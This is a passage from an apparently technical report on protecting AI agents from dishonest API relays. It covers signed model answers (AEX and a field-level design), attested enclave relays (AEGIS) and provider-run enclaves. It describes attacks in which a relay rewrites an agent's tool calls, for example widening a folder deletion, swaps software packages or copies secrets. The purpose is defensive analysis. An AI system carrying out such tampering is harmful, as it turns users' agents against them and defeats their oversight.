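This tolerance applies to the headers, but a model's answer is in the message body. The standard covers the body only through a hash of its content. Model interfaces write the body in JSON, a text format for structured data, and a relay that decodes JSON and writes it out again can change the bytes without changing the meaning:

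```
provider sends:   {"tool": "delete_folder", "path": "build/tmp"}
relay forwards:   {"path":"build/tmp","tool":"delete_folder"}
```

Both lines ask for the same action, but their hashes differ. A signature for model answers therefore needs canonicalisation rules for JSON as well.

### AEX: tying the answer to the request

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes such a signature for existing model interfaces. It adds one field to the provider's answer and leaves the rest alone. Guan calls the field "attestation", but it needs no special hardware. For an ordinary answer the scheme works like this:

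1. The client asks for a signature and can include a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
2. The client and the provider each convert the request to canonical JSON, which fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way of writing numbers. Each then hashes the result together with the nonce.
3. The provider converts and hashes its finished answer in the same way, leaving out the signature field.
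4. The provider signs a statement that contains both hashes.
5. The client recomputes both hashes from what it sent and what it received, compares them with the signed ones, and checks the signature with the provider's public key.

Signing the request together with the answer lets the user detect when a relay has sent a different question and returned the genuine answer to it.

The client's signature can cover the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. The second mode suits a company gateway that adds a tracking number to each request. The third also records which of the named fields were absent, much as DKIM does for header lines. So if the interface has a separate field for the system prompt, and the client names that field but omits it from the request, a relay that inserts a system prompt will cause a mismatch. A relay can change any field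 the signature doesn't cover, so the client should leave a field uncovered only if it can't influence the model.

Canonical JSON doesn't standardise the contents of strings, and OpenAI's format carries a tool's arguments as a string inside the message. A relay that changes the spacing in that string would break the signature without changing what the tool does.

#### One changed argument

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete temporary build files, and the model returns a call to delete the folder `build/tmp`. The provider signs the pair (R1, A1), where R1 is the hash of the client's request and A1 is the hash of the model's answer. These labels stand in for the real hashes, which are 64 characters long in this scheme.

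| What happens on the way | Hashes the client computes | Signed pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R1, A1 | R1, A1 | The client runs the call |
| The relay reorders the fields | R1, A1 | R1, A1 | The client runs the call |
| The relay changes `build/tmp` to `build` | R1, A2 | R1, A1 | Rejected, because the answer doesn't match |
| The relay also changes A1 to A2 in the signed statement | R1, A2 | R1, A2 | Rejected, because the signature is invalid |
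| The relay changes the request before the model sees it | R1, A3 | R2, A3 | Rejected, because the request doesn't match |
| The relay removes the signature | R1, A1 | None | The client's own policy decides |

In the third row, the altered call still fits the tool's schema and names a real folder, so a policy gate might well allow it. The signature check rejects it regardless of whether deleting `build` is a good idea.

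The last row matters to whoever configures the client. AEX has a "required" flag that makes a service fail visibly if it can't sign. But the request hash doesn't cover that flag, so a dishonest relay could remove it along with the signature. The client therefore has to refuse unsigned answers itself.

#### Answers that arrive in pieces

Providers often stream an answer, sending it in small pieces as the model writes. If the provider signed each piece separately, a relay could drop or reorder pieces without breaking any signature. AEX instead links the pieces in a hash chain:

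```
chain(0) = hash( request hash, effective request hash )
piece(i) = hash( i, canonical JSON of piece i )
chain(i) = hash( chain(i-1), piece(i) )
```

The effective request is the version the model receives, and its hash equals the ordinary request hash if nobody has declared a change. Guan also adds a fixed label at several points, so that a hash made for one purpose can't be used for another. After *n* pieces, the provider signs chain(*n*). Each value in the chain depends on all the earlier ones, so changing, dropping, adding or moving any piece gives a different final value.

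The signature arrives with the last piece of the answer, so a missing signature shows that the answer was cut short. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, which let the client verify the part received so far. An agent that runs tool calls while the answer is still arriving should wait until a checkpoint or the final signature covers each call, since otherwise it would run the call before verifying it.

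#### Receipts for permitted changes

AEX uses receipts to allow declared changes, such as an employer's proxy removing customers' names from prompts. The proxy signs a receipt stating that it turned a request with hash R1 into one with hash R2 under a named policy. The final signature includes the receipt, so the client can follow an unbroken chain from the request it sent to the request the model answered. A relay that makes an undeclared change has no receipt from a party the client trusts, so the chain breaks.

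Receipts can also cover changes to answers. The provider signs its original answer, and each permitted intermediary signs a record of its change. AEX doesn't allow checkpoints when a streamed answer is altered, because a signature on part of the original stream wouldn't apply to the altered one. The client therefore has to wait until the stream ends to verify the answer.

A receipt shows whether a change was declared, but not whether it was harmful. Guan states that AEX doesn't show that a permitted change was correct or no larger than necessary. The client may see only a hash of the original answer. An attacker who took over the name-removing proxy could rewrite a command and sign a receipt for it under the usual policy name. The receipt would show that the proxy's key signed the change, which would help an investigation but wouldn't stop the command.

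Guan built a prototype that ran entirely on one computer, with a simulator in place of the model. In five kinds of successful exchange, with 20 runs each, every answer verified. The median checking time ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so the scheme takes little computation. No provider or commercial relay took part, so the results are weak evidence about how often ordinary relays would break the signatures.

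### Signing only what the agent executes

Luo and colleagues propose a narrower signature that covers only the parts of the answer that determine what the agent does. These are the finish reason, which records why the model stopped, and the tool calls, including their order, identifiers, names and arguments. The signature does not cover the prose, the usage figures or the fields that identify the model.

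A signing gateway sits in front of the model, and a small program called a shim sits beside the agent. Neither the agent nor the model needs any changes. For request *q* and executable part *c*, the gateway signs

```
b = ( session, turn, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)) )
```

where *H* is a hash and *κ* is the canonicalisation. The session and turn numbers prevent a relay from reusing a genuine signed action at another point in the conversation. The shim rebuilds *b* from its own copies and passes the action to the agent only if everything matches. It also signs outgoing requests, so the gateway can reject an altered request before the model runs.

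The shim already has a record of which providers sign their answers and which keys they use, so it treats a missing signature from one of them as a failure. The relay therefore can't avoid the check by removing the signature or reporting that the provider doesn't sign. It can block the message, but the user would notice.

| | AEX | Luo and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider signs | The whole answer | Tool calls and the finish reason |
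| Rewording the prose | Needs a receipt | Needs no permission |
| Changing a tool call | Needs a receipt | Always fails |
| Missing signature | The client's policy decides | Always a failure |
| Where an altered request fails | At the client, after the model has answered | At the gateway, before the model runs |

The narrower design, a field-level signature, doesn't require relays to cooperate. Under AEX, a relay that adds its own price to each answer has to start signing receipts, and clients have to decide whether to trust its key. A field-level signature doesn't cover the price, so the relay can add it without signing anything. But the signature doesn't cover the model's prose either, so it doesn't protect someone who only reads the model's advice.

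Luo and colleagues are less clear about how much of the request the signature covers. They define *κ* by tool calls and the finish reason, which a user's question doesn't contain, and they don't say how it treats the question's wording. An implementer would have to make the signature cover the wording, or a relay could change the question and pass on a correctly signed action. Their optional sealing layer would also help, because it encrypts the message body between the shim and the gateway and makes changes detectable. However, a relay that has to inspect prompts, such as Northquay's card filter, couldn't work with sealed messages.

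#### Results

Luo and colleagues ran their gateway on the relay program New API. The shim rejected all 411 altered coding answers that they replayed. It accepted all 694 unaltered answers in a separate test on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The added work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167 percent of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. The percentage would be higher for a faster model, but 3 milliseconds is negligible for almost any agent.

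The result on false rejections is the least certain. With none in 694, the true rate for similar traffic could still be about 0.4 percent, which would interrupt an agent roughly once a day if it makes 300 calls daily. The tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues say they didn't test relays that reassemble streamed answers or translate between providers' formats, and translation is one of the main reasons companies use LiteLLM. A pilot should therefore run the company's own traffic through its own relay before the shim starts blocking anything.

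Rejecting an altered answer doesn't recover the original, so a dishonest relay can still make tasks fail, although it can no longer choose what the agent does. On AgentDojo, the defence stopped every altered action, but agents completed only 80.9 percent of users' tasks under attack, compared with 87.2 percent without an attack.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid provider signature shows that the holder of the provider's key signed this answer as a response to this request. The answer may still be wrong. For example, the signature would be valid even if the model misunderstood the developer and proposed deleting the wrong folder.

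The signature also doesn't rule out a hidden prompt. Guan notes that the provider may add instructions, retrieve documents or apply policies that the signed statement omits. Nor can the signature establish which model weights ran, because a provider could serve a cheaper model and sign its answer in the same way. The user still has to trust the provider about all of this, as on a direct connection.

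A client also has to check who signed an answer, because under AEX a relay can sign answers with its own key and name, and the signature will be mathematically valid. For tool calls, the client should require a signature from the provider.

### Getting the right public key

All of this depends on the client having the provider's real public key. In AEX, the client fetches the key over HTTPS from a standard address on the signer's domain. An inspection proxy can re-sign that connection, so it could supply its own public key and sign whatever answers it liked. The signature, which was supposed to remove the need to trust the root store, would then depend on it.

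Luo and colleagues allow the same kind of download if the client can reach the provider without going through the relay. Otherwise, they build the key and the signing policy into the shim, whose installation package is also signed. This works against a relay, but they acknowledge that it fails if the relay's operator also distributes the client. A customer who downloads a ready-made client from a cheap relay's website should assume that the operator chose the keys in it.

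Even a built-in key doesn't protect against someone who controls the device. A preinstalled program with Superfish's access could replace the provider's key in the client's files, or replace the client itself. Signatures therefore defend well against an outside relay but poorly against whoever administers the device. An assessor can check for a substituted key by comparing the client's copy with one obtained on a separate device over a different network.

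### What providers offer so far

Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, as it stood on 22 May 2026, and found no provider that issued a certificate for each whole answer. Anthropic and Google signed parts of the model's reasoning. OpenAI checked the structure of tool calls but didn't sign them, and Amazon kept audit logs without signing individual calls.

Ansari rates the signing of tool calls as "currently deployable" and counts two providers that offer it, but his count is based on the reasoning signatures that only the provider can check. He says a form that outsiders could verify would be stronger but is not yet deployed. A second rater who reviewed a sample of his ratings placed tool-call signing one step further from readiness.

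He puts certificates for whole answers at roughly five to ten years away, but his definition also requires the certificate to identify the model's weights and the enclave in which it ran. Guan, and Luo and colleagues, propose much simpler signatures. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could put the signature in one extra header line and publish its key on its own website. The main obstacle is that providers have to decide to do this.

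Customers can't make that decision for them. A company could sign answers at its own gateway, which would expose changes made between the gateway and its laptops. But an attacker who took over the gateway could use its signing key, so Northquay would still need a policy gate on each laptop.

### Why the algorithms should be replaceable

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

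*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who advised people after a briefing to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. DKIM's original signatures use RSA, while AEX and the design by Luo and colleagues both use Ed25519, an elliptic-curve method. Nobody has said publicly that Ed25519 is broken, but a relay that could forge its signatures could write its own tool calls, and the client would accept them.

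Tsai also quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. Forgery is less of a risk than decryption for old messages, because a client checks a tool call's signature within moments and the algorithm has to withstand attack only at that time. Signed answers in a log are an exception, because they lose value as evidence once anyone could have forged them.

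A client should not be built around one algorithm. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the whole system. In DKIM, for example, each signature identifies its algorithm and key, and a domain can publish old and new keys side by side while it changes over. AEX's signatures also identify their algorithm and key, although the scheme requires every implementation to support Ed25519.

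If the message names the algorithm, a relay could try to steer the client towards a weak one that the client still accepts. The 2011 DKIM standard required receiving servers to support an older hash even though it strongly encouraged senders to use a newer one. A client for model answers should keep its own list of acceptable algorithms, update it through a channel the relay doesn't control, and remove an old algorithm as soon as the client's providers stop using it.

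## Relays that prove which program they run

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that, unlike signed answers, needs nothing from the providers. Their relay, AEGIS, handles messages inside an enclave that the relay's operator can't look into, and the client checks which program is running there before it sends anything.

### How a client identifies the program

Whoever runs a server can normally read its memory. An enclave prevents this because the processor isolates part of the memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. But an enclave would shield a program that steals passwords just as well as an honest one, so the client also needs attestation:

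1. When the enclave starts, the platform hashes the program loaded into it. This hash is the measurement, and changing one line of the program changes it.
2. The client sends a fresh nonce.
3. The platform signs a document that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the certificate that the enclave presents on this connection.
4. The client checks the signature and compares all three values with the ones it expects.

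The nonce stops the operator from presenting an old document. The certificate hash ties the document to the live connection. Without the hash, an approved program could supply the document while a different program on the same server handled the connection.

AEGIS runs on Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among customers, signs the attestation document. If an enclave starts in debug mode, its document has only zeros in place of the measurements, and AEGIS's client rejects it.

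The signature on the attestation document leads back to AWS, not to a root in the laptop's root store. An inspection proxy between the client and the relay would present a re-signed certificate whose hash wouldn't match the one in the document, so the client would send nothing. An employer that inspects traffic would have to exempt the relay or do without it.

A matching measurement shows only that the expected program is running. Somebody still has to find out what that program does.

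### Audit the source, then pin the hash

For each release, AEGIS's operator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the resulting measurement. The operator signs this bundle and enters it in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. A customer, or someone the customer trusts, then reads the code, checks the log entry and builds the program. The build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same measurement. If the new measurement matches the published one, the client pins it, which means storing it as the only measurement the client will accept.

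The log makes it hard for an operator to show one customer a clean version of the program and run another for everyone else. A single client can't tell whether the log shows everyone the same contents, so this protection also depends on outsiders who monitor it.

Few customers will read source code for every update. Xie and colleagues therefore keep the enclave program small and leave logins, account selection, billing and the management screens on the operator's ordinary server, the host. Changes to those parts don't affect the measurement. A customer who doesn't want to rebuild the program can accept new measurements signed with a key they already trust, but then they rely on the key's holder to have audited it.

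### Check first, send afterwards

The agent connects to a small program on the user's own computer, which Xie and colleagues call a sidecar. The sidecar opens the connection to the enclave and applies this rule:

```
send the request only if
    the platform's signature is valid and debugging is off
    measurement      = the pinned measurement
    nonce            = the nonce just sent
    certificate hash = hash of this connection's certificate
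```

If any condition fails, the sidecar sends neither the request nor the user's credential for the relay. Earlier relays also used enclaves, but their clients check the evidence only after sending the request, according to Xie and colleagues.

Checking which program a relay runs protects the secrets in a prompt only if the client checks before sending it. If the check fails then, the only result is a failed request, whereas a client that checks afterward may learn that it has already given a database password to an unknown program.

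Verifying the connection first also helps with streamed answers. In AEGIS, every piece of an answer travels over the connection that the sidecar has already verified, so the agent can act on a tool call immediately instead of waiting for a signature that covers it.

The sidecar checks once per session and afterwards accepts only the certificate it verified. If the enclave restarts with a new certificate, the connection fails until the sidecar has checked again.

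### What the enclave does with a message

AEGIS replaces the user's relay credential with the provider's key, passes on an approved set of headers, and forwards the request body byte for byte. It returns the answer in the same way and sends the end-of-stream marker only when the provider has finished, so the client can tell when an answer has been cut off.

The program only forwards messages, without filtering prompts, translating formats or storing text. Xie and colleagues chose this partly for brevity, but also so that attestation, which proves which program ran, would show that messages arrived unchanged. If an enclave program edits messages, the customer still has to judge every edit it might make.

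This restriction rules out some jobs that companies want a relay to do. AEGIS could manage Northquay's keys and budgets, but it could not run the company's card filter. Northquay could move the filter to the laptops, where it would run before encryption, or put it in the enclave and accept a longer audit. A company that uses LiteLLM to translate between providers' formats would face the same choice.

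The permitted destinations are part of the measured program, because a program that forwards faithfully could still forward to the wrong place. The host selects a destination by name and can't supply an address. The version that Xie and colleagues tested listed three destinations. The enclave rejects any name not on the list and doesn't follow redirects from a provider.

The enclave then checks the provider's certificate against public root certificates that are also part of the measured program, so an extra root on the host or the laptop has no effect on this check. A public authority that wrongly issued a certificate in the provider's name could still defeat the check. Pinning the provider's key would prevent this, but each time the provider changed its key, requests would fail until the operator published a new release.

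After each request, the enclave reports token counts, status and response time to the host, which needs them for billing. The two kinds of call between host and enclave have 18 fields in total, none of which can carry message text or a network address.

### How AEGIS performed

Xie and colleagues tested the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described: altering a tool call, substituting a software package, doing either only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary relay, but AEGIS blocked them. A recording of the traffic on the AEGIS host contained only encrypted data.

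AEGIS improves on outside testing most when an operator alters answers only under certain conditions, because the tests may never meet those conditions. With AEGIS, the operator never has a readable answer to alter.

AEGIS's own designers ran these tests, which show that particular safeguards work but don't measure how often an attacker would fail. Xie and colleagues also give mathematical proofs, which assume that the hardware and cryptography are sound and that the program forwards messages unchanged. The audit has to justify that last assumption.

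AEGIS's forwarding code has 851 lines in five files. Xie and colleagues used a broader count to compare AEGIS with the nearest open-source alternative, and found 1,236 lines in AEGIS and 10,434 in the alternative. The enclave also contains a toolkit and a base system, which have to be correct too. Many other projects share both, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the community can audit them once.

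In a test of whether an audit of this size is practical, two coding agents looked for ten faults planted in separate copies of the code. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. Neither flagged the clean version. One of the two faults Codex missed let the host change the model named in a request, which a dishonest operator might want to do.

Ten planted faults are too few to show that an agent can replace a careful human auditor. An auditor that caught 74 percent of such faults would still find all ten about 5 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot. A hostile author's faults would probably also be better hidden than the faults planted for a test.

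The cost in time is small:

| What Xie and colleagues measured | Median added time |
|---|---|
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 milliseconds |
| The same forwarding code without an enclave | 3.7 milliseconds |
| Request of 1 megabyte | 52 milliseconds |
| Request of 4 megabytes | 183 milliseconds |

Opening a verified session takes another 12 milliseconds. The figures in the table come from a test version connected to a local stand-in for the provider, so they exclude the provider's delays. With the real version, all 300 requests to OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google succeeded, with median response times of roughly a second. A coding agent's requests can grow large because it resends its history, but even 52 milliseconds would be hard to notice in a response that takes about a second.

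### What the operator can still learn and do

The operator can't read the messages but can see their sizes and timing. When an answer arrives in pieces, the sizes can reveal the length of each token, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed text from such lengths. They think a relay's operator could do this more easily than an outside eavesdropper, because every connection passes through the operator's server. The enclave could pad the pieces to a uniform size, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet. The current version is therefore not fully confidential, which matters for customers with very sensitive conversations.

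AEGIS also leaves the providers' keys on the host. If code like that in the malicious LiteLLM releases entered the host's software, it could steal those keys, even though it couldn't read conversations. If it entered the enclave program, the measurement would change, and clients would refuse to connect unless somebody had approved the new version. Xie and colleagues suggest a later extension that would encrypt the keys so that only the enclave can use them.

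The provider still receives every request in readable form, and AEGIS assumes the provider is honest. The operator can also refuse requests or cut connections, though the client will notice.

AEGIS's threat model excludes attacks on the hardware. Published physical attacks imply that attestation is unreliable against someone who can handle the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) places this threat outside the company's promises, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, considers it exactly what enclaves are supposed to stop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that customers have to judge an enclave's surroundings separately from its attestation. An operator who rents enclaves from AWS doesn't normally have physical access to the machines, but one who keeps the servers in a back office does. An assessor should therefore ask where the enclave is and who can enter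 the room.

### Enclaves run by the provider

A provider can run the model itself in an enclave, which also limits what the provider's own staff can see. Apple has done this since 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The device checks the server's software before sending a request.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements that still apply there:

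- Servers keep no user data after a request.
- Technical measures enforce the guarantees.
- Nobody has privileged access to a running server.
- An attacker can't single out one user's requests.
- Outside researchers can verify the claims.

The new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA's AI chips and a Google security chip. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a failure at one isn't enough to forge it. AEGIS relies on AWS alone. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware in use at Google to reduce the risk that someone substitutes a compromised part.

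Apple said in June that the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview, so an assessor should ask which protections are now active. Apple decides which server software its devices accept. It promises to publish every program in the form that runs on the servers so that researchers can catch a harmful version, but ordinary users depend on researchers to check. Attested software can also have ordinary flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a $150,000 award for one in Private Cloud Compute's start-up software.

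Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes an update that lets Google's similar service remember information across a user's devices. This makes the service more useful but harder to secure, because an enclave that keeps data must detect when its host restores an old copy. AEGIS avoids this problem by keeping nothing between requests.

Small companies can do this too. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal application's paid service, which runs the model for people whose computers can't. The application checks signed evidence about the processor, the software that started on the machine and the AI chip, and sends nothing if any check fails. The expected values are built into the open-source application, so the company can't change them for one user without releasing a new version. jer and extro also published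 a list of known gaps they are still working on.

Speed is no longer a strong objection to enclaves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, with the right software and settings, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that enclaves also benefit providers by making a model's weights harder to steal. But a provider could protect its weights this way without letting customers check the program, and customers gain little assurance unless they can check it.

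A provider's enclave protects only the models the provider runs in it. A developer who wants another company's model still needs a connection to that company, and perhaps a relay. Xie and colleagues note that if the relay could verify the provider's enclave as well, it could forward encrypted messages without reading them, but their prototype doesn't do this.

### Who should act

Liu and colleagues want providers to sign their answers, because only the provider can vouch for what the model wrote. Xie and colleagues agree that checks on the client aren't enough, but argue that customers and relay operators can't assume providers will build anything for them. They disagree more about whom customers can expect to act than about what would work.

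The case for signing is strongest for untrustworthy relays. If clients checked the signatures, a handful of providers could protect the customers of every relay, with or without the operators' consent. AEGIS needs each operator to adopt it, and a dishonest one won't. Xie and colleagues answer that attestation at least lets customers tell relays apart, and that organisations can refuse any relay without it. A company's purchasing department might well do that, but someone looking for the cheapest access on a marketplace probably won't.

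AEGIS has the advantage on secrecy, and a company that controls its own relay can adopt the design without asking a provider. A signature proves that an answer is genuine after the relay has already read the request. (The optional encryption in Luo and colleagues' design would fix this, but it too needs a partner on the provider's side.)

The table compares the approaches against the assumptions that a relay breaks. The last column applies when the client itself checks the provider's enclave.

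| Assumption | Signed answers | AEGIS | Provider's enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the way can read the request | No | Yes, apart from sizes and timing | Yes, apart from sizes and timing |
| The real provider is at the other end | Yes, once the answer arrives | Yes | Yes |
| A substitute certificate would fail | No | Yes | Yes |
| The request and earlier turns arrive unaltered | Yes, if the signature covers them | Yes | Yes |
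| The answer arrives unaltered | Yes, for the parts it covers | Yes | Yes |
| The named model answered | On the provider's word, if covered | On the provider's word | Yes, if the measurement covers the model |
| Reported usage is true | On the provider's word, if covered | The provider's count arrives intact, but the operator writes the bill | On the provider's word |

All three approaches make safety training and human approval as effective as they are on a direct connection, because both work normally whenever the tool call arrives unaltered.

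Guan regards signing and attestation as complementary, since attestation identifies the program and a signature ties one answer to one request. An enclave could hold the signing key. A signed answer can also serve as evidence in a later dispute, whereas AEGIS's proof applies only to the live session. Xie and colleagues say signed receipts could be added to AEGIS.

Until providers sign, a company that runs a relay only to manage keys and budgets has good reason to try AEGIS's design. It would lose nothing if providers started signing later. A company that needs filtering or translation gets less from the design and should keep the policy gates on its laptops.

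### When someone else controls the device

Software with enough control over the user's computer can defeat attestation for the same reason that it can defeat signatures. The sidecar runs on that computer, and Xie and colleagues count it among the parts that must be correct. The software can replace the sidecar, change the pinned measurement, or leave both alone and read the prompt as the user types it.

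An added root certificate alone doesn't give that much control, because the sidecar would reject the re-signed certificate. But a preinstalled program with VisualDiscovery's access could probably alter the sidecar as well. Attestation lets a user verify a stranger's server from a computer they trust, but it can't make that computer trustworthy, so an assessor has to determine who controls the device before relying on attestation or signatures.
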